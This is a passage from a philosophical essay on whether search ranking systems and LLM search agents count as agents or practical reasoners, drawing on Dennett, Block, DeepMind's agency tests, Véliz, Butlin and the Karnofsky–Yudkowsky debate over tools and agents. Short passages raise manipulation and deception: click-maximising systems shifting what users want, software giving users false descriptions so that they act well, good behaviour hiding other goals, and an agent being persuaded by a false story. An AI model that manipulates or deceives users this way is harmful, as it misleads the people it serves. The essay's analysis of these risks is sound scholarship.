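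No one predicts search results from the voltages in Google's servers. An engineer can use the design stance to predict, for example, that a closed pub's page will lose its advantage after about 13 months, when the old clicks drop out of the data. A site owner who doesn't know about that data may do quite well with the intentional stance. She reasons that Google wants pages that answer the question, rewrites her page to answer it, and expects it to rank higher. If it doesn't, she can't tell whether Google wants something else, hasn't registered the change, or wants nothing at all.

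In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing beliefs and wants to a machine is "sometimes correct if done conservatively". His notorious example was the thermostat, to which he ascribed only three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, although nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines whose structure is known, but most useful when people know little about the structure.

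He also thought this kind of description was sometimes necessary to express what someone knows about a machine's state. Suppose a pub manager finds that Google still shows the pub's old opening hours. She doesn't know which database holds the mistake, or whether several do. If she says "Google thinks we close at nine", she can report what she knows without guessing how the software works.

Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim that a thermostat has beliefs his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. Searle was making fun of it, but the claim also faces a serious objection, because if a thermostat has beliefs, it is hard to see what lacks them.

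### If everything has a goal

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily goals can be attributed to things. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so. A rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. The same problem arises when researchers try to infer from a system's behaviour which reward function it maximises, meaning a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A rule that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

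In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined and as abstract as a centre of gravity, but Dennett doubts that such objects are useful to science, while engineers use centres of gravity to work out whether a crane will tip over. His test for a real pattern is whether it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of them. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, stresses that such patterns exist objectively, because whether data are compressible is a mathematical fact.

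Suppose an auditor records which of two pages a search engine ranked first for each of 10,000 queries. The plain list takes 10,000 bits. If the rule "the more relevant page comes first" holds for 9,500 of them, she can record the rule and the 500 exceptions instead, which takes about 2,900 bits. Describing the engine's goal as showing exactly the results it showed would save no space, because stating that goal requires listing all 10,000 results.

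Describing a search algorithm by its goal shortens an explanation most when the goal itself is quick to state. The goal can be stated briefly to someone who already knows what makes a page relevant to a question about flu, but the statement would be very long for a reader who had to be told what flu is and why anyone asks about it.

*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects that the way data scientists work doesn't fit Dennett's picture of high-level models as compressed records of fine detail. Another worry is that analysts can divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways. A second auditor might find that "the page with more links comes first" has 400 exceptions, most of them different from the first auditor's. Dennett accepts that two people may find different real patterns in the same data. His test therefore rules out the rock's goals, but it doesn't guarantee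 that a search engine has only one goal.

Even when a goal gives a good short description of a program's behaviour, it remains open whether the program literally has that goal or only acts as if it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the as-if reading, while List thinks the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good evidence for the literal one. Dennett's position is closer to List's, because he holds that the pattern in the behaviour is real whether or not anyone uses it. But some philosophers think agency depends on what produces the behaviour, not on the pattern in it.

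### The lookup table

Ned Block made the best-known argument of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as an intelligent person, but all the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. Block concluded that behaving like an intelligent person doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, because intelligence depends on how the system produces its behaviour.

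Suppose a search engine saves the results for one of its most common queries, such as "flu symptoms", and shows everyone the saved copy for the next hour. The list is the same one the ranking system would have produced, but the system does not rank results for that query during that hour. If there was a goal, it guided the earlier process that made the copy.

Defenders of the intentional stance reply that no real machine could hold Block's whole table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10²⁰ possible five-word queries, and a computer that saved a billion results a second would need about 3,000 years to store results for them all. A system that handles most of these queries well must therefore do so without storing a result for each one. Good behaviour across a wide range of queries is thus evidence against a lookup table, but it isn't yet evidence for a goal, because sorting pages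 by their links doesn't require a stored result for every query either.

The intentional stance can be useful even for a system that doesn't plan ahead. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Its policy network can play at a high level by choosing a move directly from the board position. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but anyone can say that it wants to win.

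### Levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), make agency depend on a "level of abstraction", which is the set of features that an observer chooses to record. At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without an immediate prompt from outside.
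- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

One of their examples is a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a single game sees it follow fixed rules, but someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve. Someone who can inspect the mechanism sees that the learning also follows fixed rules.

A ranking system that engineers regularly retrain on clicks gives similar results:

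| What the observer records | Interactivity | Autonomy | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query and its results | Yes | No | No |
| Queries, clicks and results over a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All the code, including the retraining program | Yes | Yes | No |

Over a year, search results sometimes change overnight without anyone typing anything, and users' clicks change how the system ranks pages. In the code, retraining is another fixed procedure that takes clicks as input and outputs new weights.

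A critic may suspect that people can get the answer they want by choosing a suitable level. Floridi and Sanders require them to state the level, which at least exposes the choice. Failing to qualify as an agent at the level of the code also can't be decisive, given List's point about mindless cells. The year-long level suits a regulator who wants to know whether last year's inspection still holds, and the level of a single query suits a searcher who wants to know why she got a particular page.

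### Goal-seeker or device

Researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, have tried to make the comparison between goals and mechanisms exact, though not on search engines. Orseau and colleagues distinguish two kinds of description. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" description names something that the system is maximising. Let *G* be the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, give to the observed behaviour, and *D* the probability that the device descriptions give to it. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

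P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had one goal for each balloon and allowed for mistakes. In the device descriptions, the next move depended only on the last move and on what was directly ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of *D* and of *G*, so the description with the lower figure is the better one.

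| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then goes to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. Switching balloons counts as agency only because the researchers allowed agents to change goals. When they did not allow this, the agent figure was 92.14 and the device description scored better. An experimenter could also steer the triangle along any path, so the goal behind the run to the magenta balloon was presumably the experimenter's.

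A toy calculation shows how much the verdict depends on the rival description. The numbers are only an illustration. For each of five queries there are two candidate pages, and an observer notes which came first. On the goal hypothesis, that the system is trying to put the more relevant page first, each result had a probability of 0.9. On the device hypothesis that it picks at random, each had a probability of 0.5. With equal priors, the probability of the goal hypothesis becomes

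0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

Now suppose the rival is that the system puts the page with more links first, with rare exceptions, and that this gives each result a probability of 0.95:

0.9⁵ / (0.9⁵ + 0.95⁵) = 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.774) ≈ 0.43

The system and its results are the same in both comparisons. After fifty observations at the same rates, the goal hypothesis would be at about 0.06 when compared with the link rule, but almost certain when compared with the coin-toss. An observer who has thought only of the coin-toss will therefore become more and more confident in the wrong description.

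Equal priors may be unfair to the simpler hypothesis. In a more general version, Orseau and colleagues halve a description's starting weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. If the link rule takes two bits more than the goal, the goal starts with odds of four to one and ends near 0.75. They stress that the result is subjective, since it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. They also leave out the design stance, though the main alternative to describing a search engine by its goal is usually describing it by its design.

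### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can stop the water as well as a valve, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. The paper uses this example against Orseau and colleagues, who consider only what a system actually does and so might take the rock for an agent.

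The main example is a mouse on ice between two squares, left and right. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, its rule for choosing depended on where the cheese was. Next, the experimenter makes the mouse's choices have no effect on where it ends up. If the mouse's rule no longer changes when she moves the cheese, the mouse had been adapting its choices for the sake of their consequences.

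Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind finds the agents in a system and the outcomes those agents care about. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best policy and that the experimenter can alter every part of the system separately. Kenton and colleagues worked through examples on paper but did not run the procedure on a real system.

By this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, since it would keep turning on the heater in the cold even if the heater had begun to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Similarly, a program that no longer learns after training usually isn't an agent, but the training process is. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever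 created them.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found this definition too dependent on how a researcher draws the model. The researcher has to label some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule for where the cheese goes. Two people can describe the same mouse with and without those labels, and Kenton's procedure finds an agent only in the labelled version. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, propose a score instead of a yes or no. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

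MEG = max E[ Σ ( log π\*(*a* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *s* is what the system observes, *a* is what it does, *n* is the number of options, and the sum runs over its decisions. The model π\* predicts what something with the goal would do. To avoid assuming that the system always succeeds, the researchers build one model for every level of success, each as random as that level allows, and use the one that best predicts the system's actions. The score is how much better this model predicts those actions, on average, than a blind guess does.

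Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. A blind guess between two moves averages −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. A ranking system that put the more relevant of two pages first 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19. Decisions with more options can provide more evidence. The maximum score for a list of ten pages, which has over 3.6 million possible orders, is about 15.1.

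MacDermott and colleagues tested the score in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid where the system must get from one corner to another while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When they made its moves more random, the score fell almost to zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to four along each edge of the corner, and the score for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the system still played perfectly. Reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. For the same reason, good results for a query that almost every page on the web answers correctly provide little evidence about a ranking system's goal.

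The score has limits when applied to search. An investigator must be able to run other policies in the same environment, which an outsider can't do with Google. She must also choose which outcomes to measure. If she measures a system's goals by its own outputs, every system that doesn't act at random can get the maximum score, and the triviality objection applies again. For a search engine, she should therefore measure what readers do with a list of results rather than the list itself.

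### Choosing a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that no test can avoid such choices. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' account of minimal agency into four conditions and find a choice in each:

- People can draw the system's boundary around the ranking code alone or around the code and its engineers.
- Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer puts in the model.
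- Someone has to decide what makes a goal more meaningful than the rock's.
- A fixed rule gives different lists for different queries, which is adaptation if any change of output counts and isn't if only a change of rule does.

They conclude that agency is relative to a "reference frame" made up of these four choices. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. A train's speed is relative to a frame too, but a passenger who wants to know when she will arrive has good reason to measure it against the ground. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one way to choose a frame, but they think it is unclear which ways are defensible.

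Whether it is justified to describe software by its goals often depends on the purpose of the inquiry. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose a Functional Intentionality Test to help people decide how much oversight an AI system needs. They drew their idea of intention partly from American case law. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it, the test covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time, and coherence. For purpose, a system that only reacts scores 0, and one that sustains its own goals across different contexts scores 4. An ordinary link-ranking algorithm would presumably score close to 0. A search service that plans a series of searches and remembers earlier ones could score higher, because Chiappetta and Mahari trace intention-like behaviour to design choices such as lasting memory and depth of planning.

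*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, since a system may behave well because doing so serves some other goal. The same difficulty arises with much simpler systems, such as those that rank search results. If relevant results bring people back to see more adverts, a system that maximises advertising revenue may return much the same lists as one that maximises relevance. To tell them apart, an investigator needs queries for which the most relevant page is not the most profitable one.

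### PageRank and a ranker that learns from clicks

PageRank, Google's 1998 formula for scoring pages by their links, does badly on most of these tests. Its rule stays the same even when people add links that change the scores. The formula fits on one line and predicts every score exactly, so no description in terms of goals can predict better. Someone who has never seen the formula might still predict scores well by assuming that it favours respected pages.

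PageRank also fails Kenton's test. If people who search for "kettle" used to want shops and now want reviews, the formula keeps ranking the shops first for as long as they have the links. PageRank together with Google's engineers passes, because the engineers can see that people are unhappy and add other signals.

A ranker that a program retrains on clicks every week adapts without an engineer's help. If people click on reviews, the reviews move up after the next retraining. Between retrainings the ranker is as fixed as PageRank, so it passes the test of adapting only when considered together with the retraining program. A full description of its learned weights is also long, so there is more to gain from a short one such as "it puts first what people will click on".

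MEG distinguishes the two systems only when people's tastes change. Suppose that before the change, both systems rank the page people prefer first in 95 per cent of pairs, so each scores 0.49. If PageRank is right only half the time after the change, its score falls to zero, while the other ranker returns to 0.49 once it has retrained. But if PageRank were wrong 95 per cent of the time, it would score 0.49 again, because MacDermott and colleagues count consistent failure as equally good evidence as consistent success that a result is no accident. They note that a minus sign would mark such cases.

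"Retrained on clicks" can also describe two designs that usually behave alike. One learns which pages people click on and sorts the pages by that. The other tries out different lists and learns which get the most clicks. Suppose the company changes the layout so that readers notice the last link first. The second design would learn to put the best page last. The first would learn that pages at the bottom were getting clicks and move them to the top, where readers would stop clicking on them. The next week it would do the same with other pages, so it would keep adapting without getting better at attracting clicks. The first design therefore fits Kenton and colleagues' one-sentence definition but not the assumption in their proof that agents choose the best policy. Only the second can reasonably be described as pursuing clicks.

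A system that pursues clicks may also get them by changing what people want. Chan and colleagues cite research in which even simple predictive algorithms, depending on their training, could shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. Other researchers had proposed to prevent this in recommendation systems by rewarding the system for the clicks a model of the user predicts instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually comes from past clicks, which already reflect how people responded to recommendations. If people responded differently, the model would change, and so would the system's policy. By their test, the system would therefore be influencing people in a goal-directed way, which its designers had meant to prevent.

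## Whether ranking results is practical reasoning

Philosophers use "practical reasoning" to mean reasoning from an end and some beliefs to a choice. A ranking system that tries out different lists and keeps the ones that get clicks may be pursuing clicks without working out what to do. Whether ranking results counts as practical reasoning depends on how much such reasoning has to include.

### What practical reasoning takes

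Suppose a woman takes the six o'clock train because she wants to eat at the Norton pub on Saturday and believes that its kitchen closes at nine. Her choice is based on an end and a belief, as the standard account of agency requires.

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this picture leaves out planning. Once the woman decides on Monday to go, she normally stops comparing ways to spend Saturday and turns down an invitation that clashes. She now has to work out how to get there, but she can leave that until Friday because a plan can be incomplete. She keeps the plan unless something gives her reason to reconsider.

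On stronger views, a reasoner must also be able to revise her end and to recognise reasons against it. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in their work on moral responsibility, distinguished recognising a reason from acting on it. If a friend tells the woman that the pub has been giving people food poisoning, she should be able to see this as a reason to eat elsewhere and to change her plans because of it.

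### Sorting by probability

The probability ranking principle is the classic account of ranking as a choice under an objective. It holds that an information retrieval (IR) system should list documents in order of how likely each is to be relevant or useful to the person searching. After William Cooper questioned the principle, the information scientist Stephen Robertson showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977) that it is valid under certain assumptions and fails without them.

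Sorting pages by their probability of being relevant can be the best choice. Suppose a page with a 0.3 chance of being relevant is directly above a page with a 0.6 chance. Swapping them doubles the chance that a reader who stops after the upper one has seen something relevant. It makes no difference to a reader who looks at both, since she can expect 0.9 relevant pages either way. The swap therefore never hurts and sometimes helps, and repeating such swaps eventually leaves the pages sorted by probability.

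Designing a ranking system involves practical reasoning, with an end (giving readers relevant pages), a belief about means and a conclusion about what to do. But a person does this reasoning once, on paper. The resulting system computes a number for each page, sorts the pages by those numbers and returns the list without comparing it with any other list.

The difference matters when the assumptions fail. According to Robertson, the main problem is that the principle treats each document independently of the rest. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people who type "norton pub" want the publisher and 40 per cent want the pub. Two pages about the publisher each have a 0.6 chance of being relevant, and the pub's own page has 0.4, so the principle puts both publisher pages first. If everyone reads two results and needs only one good one, that order helps 60 per cent of them, while putting the pub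 second would help them all. Scoring pages one at a time can't reveal this, however accurate the scores are, so engineers have to notice the problem and add something, such as Google's rule limiting how many results come from one site.

Relevance also comes in degrees. One page may be almost certain to help a little, while another probably won't help but would answer the question completely if it did. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) concluded that neither ranking by probability nor ranking by degree is adequate alone, and that no single principle can replace the two. They thought the only general solution would be to explore how every possible ranking would affect the user. A system that did this would compare its possible actions by their consequences, which is much closer to deliberation than sorting is. Robertson and Belkin expected practical systems to use approximations.

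### Changing the objective

An invented example shows what happens to the end when somebody rewrites the objective. Three pages, P, Q and R, compete for one query. A page's click rate is the share of searchers who click on it when they see it, and for simplicity this rate doesn't depend on the page's position. Multiplying the click rate by the share of visitors who are satisfied gives the rate of satisfied visits.

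| Page | Click rate | Satisfied after a click | Satisfied visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Ranking by clicks puts the results in the order P, Q, R. Perhaps P has an exciting title but little content. An engineer reads the complaints and changes the objective to satisfied visits, and the order becomes Q, R, P. Of every hundred people who see the top result, 36 now click on it and leave satisfied, up from 18.

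The engineer's end probably hasn't changed. She wanted useful results all along and revised only her belief about the means, after learning that clicks were a poor sign of usefulness. Her managers' end may not have changed either, if they wanted people to keep coming back. If anything here has a new end, it is the ranking system, which used to put the most clicked page first and now doesn't. But the system didn't get this end by reasoning. The complaints gave the engineer a reason to change the formula, and the system ran the new one the next day.

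The system can respond to some facts without her. If searchers learn to avoid P and its click rate falls to 0.40, the old click ranker moves to Q, P, R. In the terms of practical reasoning, it has a new belief and the same end. Seventy per cent of P's visitors leave dissatisfied, which is a good reason not to rank by clicks at all. But the click ranker could have this figure in its logs for years without changing the order, because the figure isn't part of the score.

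Engineers could automate the revision with a program that tries both objectives and keeps the one that brings more people back the following week. This program would switch from clicks to satisfied visits with no engineer involved. It still could not evaluate whether people ought to come back, and adding another level above it would only raise the same question about that level's objective.

Real changes of objective resemble the engineer's. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would give local news more weight in its users' feeds. Klinger (2018), in *Wer hat Angst vor Algorithmen?* ("Who's afraid of algorithms?"), points out that whenever programmers in California adjust the system, they influence how much local news people see. Her article draws partly on *The end of media logics?* (2018), a paper on algorithms and agency that she wrote with Jakob Svensson. She denies that "the Google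 algorithm" exists and describes complex systems of automated decisions in which people constantly intervene. She also cites Robert Kowalski's 1979 definition, which divides an algorithm into the knowledge it uses to solve a problem and the control that determines how it uses that knowledge. Neither part includes the problem itself, so on this definition an algorithm has something like beliefs and a method, and people supply the goal.

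*What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* observes that people who build music recommendation systems often argue that the systems work because their builders know and care about music, which shapes the many small choices they make. If they are right, much of the judgement about what is worth recommending happens before the software runs.

Ranking counts as practical reasoning only in the thin sense that the system orders pages by its estimates of how well each one serves an objective. Some sociologists require even less for agency. For Susanne Krasmann, agency means making a difference, which requires no consciousness, motives or intention. A ranking system has agency by that definition, but so does a flood, which means that having agency in this sense doesn't show that something reasons.

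### Véliz on algorithms and reasons

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks algorithms lack even the beginnings of the stronger capacities. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she imagines creatures that give to charity and betray their friends exactly as people do but feel nothing. She argues that such creatures would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in some of the work they do.

She starts from Nomy Arpaly's list of eight meanings philosophers have given autonomy and sets six aside. Acting without help, for example, can't be enough, because tornadoes also act without help. She keeps self-governance and responsiveness to reasons, and finds neither in algorithms. People have to set an algorithm's goals, and no reason could convince it to change them. "You cannot *persuade* an algorithm to do something through giving it good reasons", she writes, because one can only programme it.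 A robot might offer to carry a woman's heavy shopping, but her struggling would be an instruction to the robot, not a reason. Another of her cases is advertising algorithms that look for poor and anxious people to whom expensive, low-quality colleges can sell degrees, and that can't wonder whether this is wrong, or quit.

The click ranker fits this description well, but Véliz's explanation of why algorithms fail is more controversial. She holds that they can't respond to reasons because they can't feel. On her view, a reason is something that matters to an agent, and nothing matters to a thing without sensations or emotions. The click ranker gives this explanation little support. The dissatisfaction of P's visitors doesn't affect its ranking because its formula leaves dissatisfaction out, and that would be true whether or not the ranker felt anything.

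Véliz is asking about moral agency, which requires more than practical reasoning. She describes psychopaths as intelligent people who lack the emotions needed to appreciate morality, and uses them to argue that making an algorithm cleverer would not make it a moral agent. But a psychopath who plans a fraud over several months is reasoning about what to do. Since people can reason practically without moral understanding, software's lack of moral understanding doesn't show that it can't reason. Véliz could answer that the psychopath at least wants the money. Her requirement would then be the weaker one that something must matter to the reasoner, and it's hard to say what would satisfy that in a machine.

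Her appeal to David Hume also creates a tension. She adopts his view that beliefs without feelings can't move anyone to act morally. Hume is also usually read as holding that reason can find the means to people's ends but can't choose their final ends. If so, people can't reason their way to final ends any more than a ranker can. The difference between the woman on the train and the ranker is then that she cares about her dinner.

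Functionalists think that being a moral agent consists in behaving like one, so they would count software as a moral agent if it responded well enough to moral reasons. Véliz replies that software follows proxies. A programmer who wants a robot not to hurt people might tell it not to make them cry, but sometimes it is right to make a child cry, for instance by vaccinating her. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the robot will go wrong in the next case nobody anticipated. Clicks fail as a proxy for useful results in the same way, and visits that satisfy users will presumably fail somewhere too, since a page of comforting falsehoods about symptoms could satisfy nearly everyone who reads it.

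### Inherited ends and learned values

People also get many of their ends from others, such as parents, schools and employers. If a library's director tells a librarian to display the most borrowed books, and he works out which shelf people pass most often, he is reasoning about means to an end someone else gave him. Unlike a ranker, he could object to the policy, but it isn't obvious that he needs this capacity to reason. A small child who pushes a chair to the cupboard to reach the biscuits seems to reason practically long before she can ask whether she ought to want biscuits. The stronger conditions may describe mature human agency better than they describe reasoning itself.

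People also often act from habit, as Bourdieu's concept of practical sense implies, but this doesn't make a ranker's sorting deliberation. And a woman who takes the same train every week out of habit can usually stop and think when she hears the line is closed.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin instead looks at how a system learned, arguing in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not. Supervised learning uses examples with the right answers attached, whereas in reinforcement learning a system tries actions and receives rewards, which are numbers its designers want it to increase. Both kinds of system meet a test Butlin takes from Fred Dretske, since both learn to give particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But supervised systems only learn better outputs for individual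 inputs. According to Butlin, reinforcement learning also takes account of what an output is good for, and the resulting systems exploit the way their outputs affect the inputs they get next.

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Someone searches for "kettle" and will search once more afterwards. The engine can rank either a shop or a buyer's guide first.

| First result | Chance of satisfaction now | Chance at the next search | Expected total |
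|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Guide | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A supervised ranker trained to predict satisfaction with the first search shows the shop. A system rewarded for the whole session can learn to show the guide, even though it is a worse result for the first search, because people who have read the guide type a better query next.

It may do so because it tried both pages on thousands of people and kept a tendency to show guides. Or it may use a model of how searchers behave to work out the totals of 0.70 and 0.90, and then pick the guide. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, thinks that reinforcement learners in general satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He says only of those that search forward through a model of their environment that their behaviour "may reasonably be called action for reasons". The system with the model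 compares its own possible actions and picks one because of where it leads, which sorting does not do. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires about as much for agency itself. It defines an agent by its ability to model what would happen if it acted one way or another, so the system with only a learned tendency would presumably not qualify.

Butlin also points out that psychologists and neuroscientists mostly regard humans and other animals as reinforcement learners. A critic therefore can't dismiss a system merely because rewards shaped it. But the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is enough for everything people do. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada calls reinforcement learning the basis of agency in artificial systems, but treats whether such an agent can be morally responsible as a further question.

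Google's learned rankers, as Pandu Nayak described them in court, probably don't meet Butlin's condition. They learn from clicks and raters' scores to judge documents for a query, which looks like supervised learning. Google runs live experiments and keeps the versions that do well, so the company and its software together respond to the effects of earlier results. But that process includes the people who review the experiments and decide what to launch.

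### Maps, recommendations and actions

Even a system that compares alternatives might only be giving advice. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned about dangerous AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. His main example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky says Google Search is the same kind of software.

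Karnofsky describes the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference between two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then displays the result to a person in a usable form, while an agent carries out the action. He thinks it is a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something, and that a tool has no reason to trick anybody.

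If the same route calculation steers a driverless car, the system becomes an agent in Karnofsky's sense, even though the calculation hasn't changed. His distinction therefore separates recommending from acting, but not reasoning from mere computing. A travel adviser, for example, may reason at length about which train a client should take and still leave the decision to her.

Search also fits his scheme less neatly than maps do. Map software calculates a drive and only displays it, whereas a ranking system carries out the action it has calculated by displaying the list. This makes little practical difference if the list reports how relevant each page is, because the searcher can treat it as advice. It matters more if the system picks the list for the clicks it will get, because the system then maximises her clicks by showing her the list. P, with its exciting title and disappointed visitors,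 would come first under such an objective, although nobody intended a trick.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute, made a more general version of this point when he answered Karnofsky. To implement the harmless-sounding instruction to describe an action's consequences to the user, a programmer has to specify what makes a description good. If the measure is how well things turn out for the user, the software may do best by telling her something false that leads her to act well. If the measure is how accurate her beliefs become, it may favour predictions that come true because she believed them. Either way, the software chooses the display for its effect on a person. He also doubted that most programs are tools, since a computer reallocates its memory and a car corrects a skid without first displaying a suggestion.

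Karnofsky's account is still right that the chance to reject a recommendation matters. A driver who dislikes a route can see the other roads on the map. A searcher can ignore the first link, but she can't see the several hundred pages that ranked too low for her to find, so her power to reject the engine's choice is rather limited.

### Search agents that revise their plans

Since 2025, several companies have offered search agents that do part of the searcher's work. Chan and colleagues mentioned an early example, WebGPT, which could look through websites for a user "to some extent". OpenAI released a more capable system, deep research, in February 2025. In May, Google announced Deep Search, a feature of AI Mode that it said could run hundreds of searches for a single question. In systems like these, a language model writes queries, reads the results and decides what to look for next.

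Suppose the woman asks such an agent for a pub in Rochester that serves food after nine on a Sunday. It plans to list the pubs and then check their kitchens' hours. The first search finds three pubs. A directory lists the Norton's kitchen as closing at ten, but a recent review gives the time as eight. The agent adds a step it hadn't planned and looks for the pub's own website, which confirms eight. It therefore drops the Norton and checks the other two.

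Such an agent meets the basic conditions much better than a ranker does. It has an end, which the woman gave it. It also has something that works as a belief about means, that the pub's own site will settle the conflict, and it runs the next query because of this. An investigator can and should test whether that is the cause, since a model may write out a plan that has little to do with what it does next. She could change the review to say ten and see whether the extra search disappears.

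It also has much of what Bratman described. The plan starts with gaps, which the agent fills as it goes, and rules out searches that don't help answer the question. The agent changes the plan only when a result gives it reason to. But these plans usually last for only one task, whereas the woman's decision to go out on Saturday has to fit with her job and her other promises.

Search agents also meet Butlin's condition if they were trained by reinforcement learning over whole tasks, as OpenAI said deep research was. Each query determines what the agent reads next, so a good query often improves a later one.

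Search agents also undo part of Karnofsky's distinction. He quotes an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to "plan its acquisition of knowledge". Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it didn't address his idea of a tool. In answer to a separate worry, that collecting data could itself be dangerous, he wrote that a tool would take its data as fixed, apart perhaps from a few safe, pre-set ways of getting more. Otherwise, he wrote, it would suggest to people what to collect and why. Search agents mostly collect data without asking. They act while they gather information and go back to recommending when they report, unless the woman also lets the agent book a table.

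It is less clear whether the agent meets the stronger conditions. If no kitchen in Rochester is open after nine, the agent may suggest eating earlier, which revises the user's request, although she decides whether to accept. It may also refuse to look for a stranger's home address, and a user can sometimes persuade it by explaining that she is trying to return a lost wallet. Véliz's remark that nobody can persuade an algorithm no longer describes how such software behaves. Véliz could fairly answer that the agent's maker trained it to refuse some requests and accept some explanations, and that a false story about a wallet might work equally well. People fall for false stories too, but a person who learns that she helped a stalker can decide that she should have a different rule. An agent whose model stays fixed between updates will usually apply the same rule to the next story until the company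 changes it.

None of this carries over to the ranking system. The agent sends its queries to a search engine, which may sort pages exactly as it would for a person. When the agent doubts the directory and looks for the pub's own site, that reasoning happens in the language model, during a single conversation. The ranker that put the directory first will do so again for the next person who asks.

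## Whether a search engine speaks to its users

A search agent that writes "the Norton's kitchen closes at eight" seems to be telling the woman something. The ranking system that supplied its links only put pages in order, and it is less clear that this tells anyone anything. People still say "Google told me", and if they mean it, they are treating the search engine as a party to an exchange. But a search engine could affect social life without being a party to anything, as a new road does when it changes which shops people use.

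### Social agents without minds

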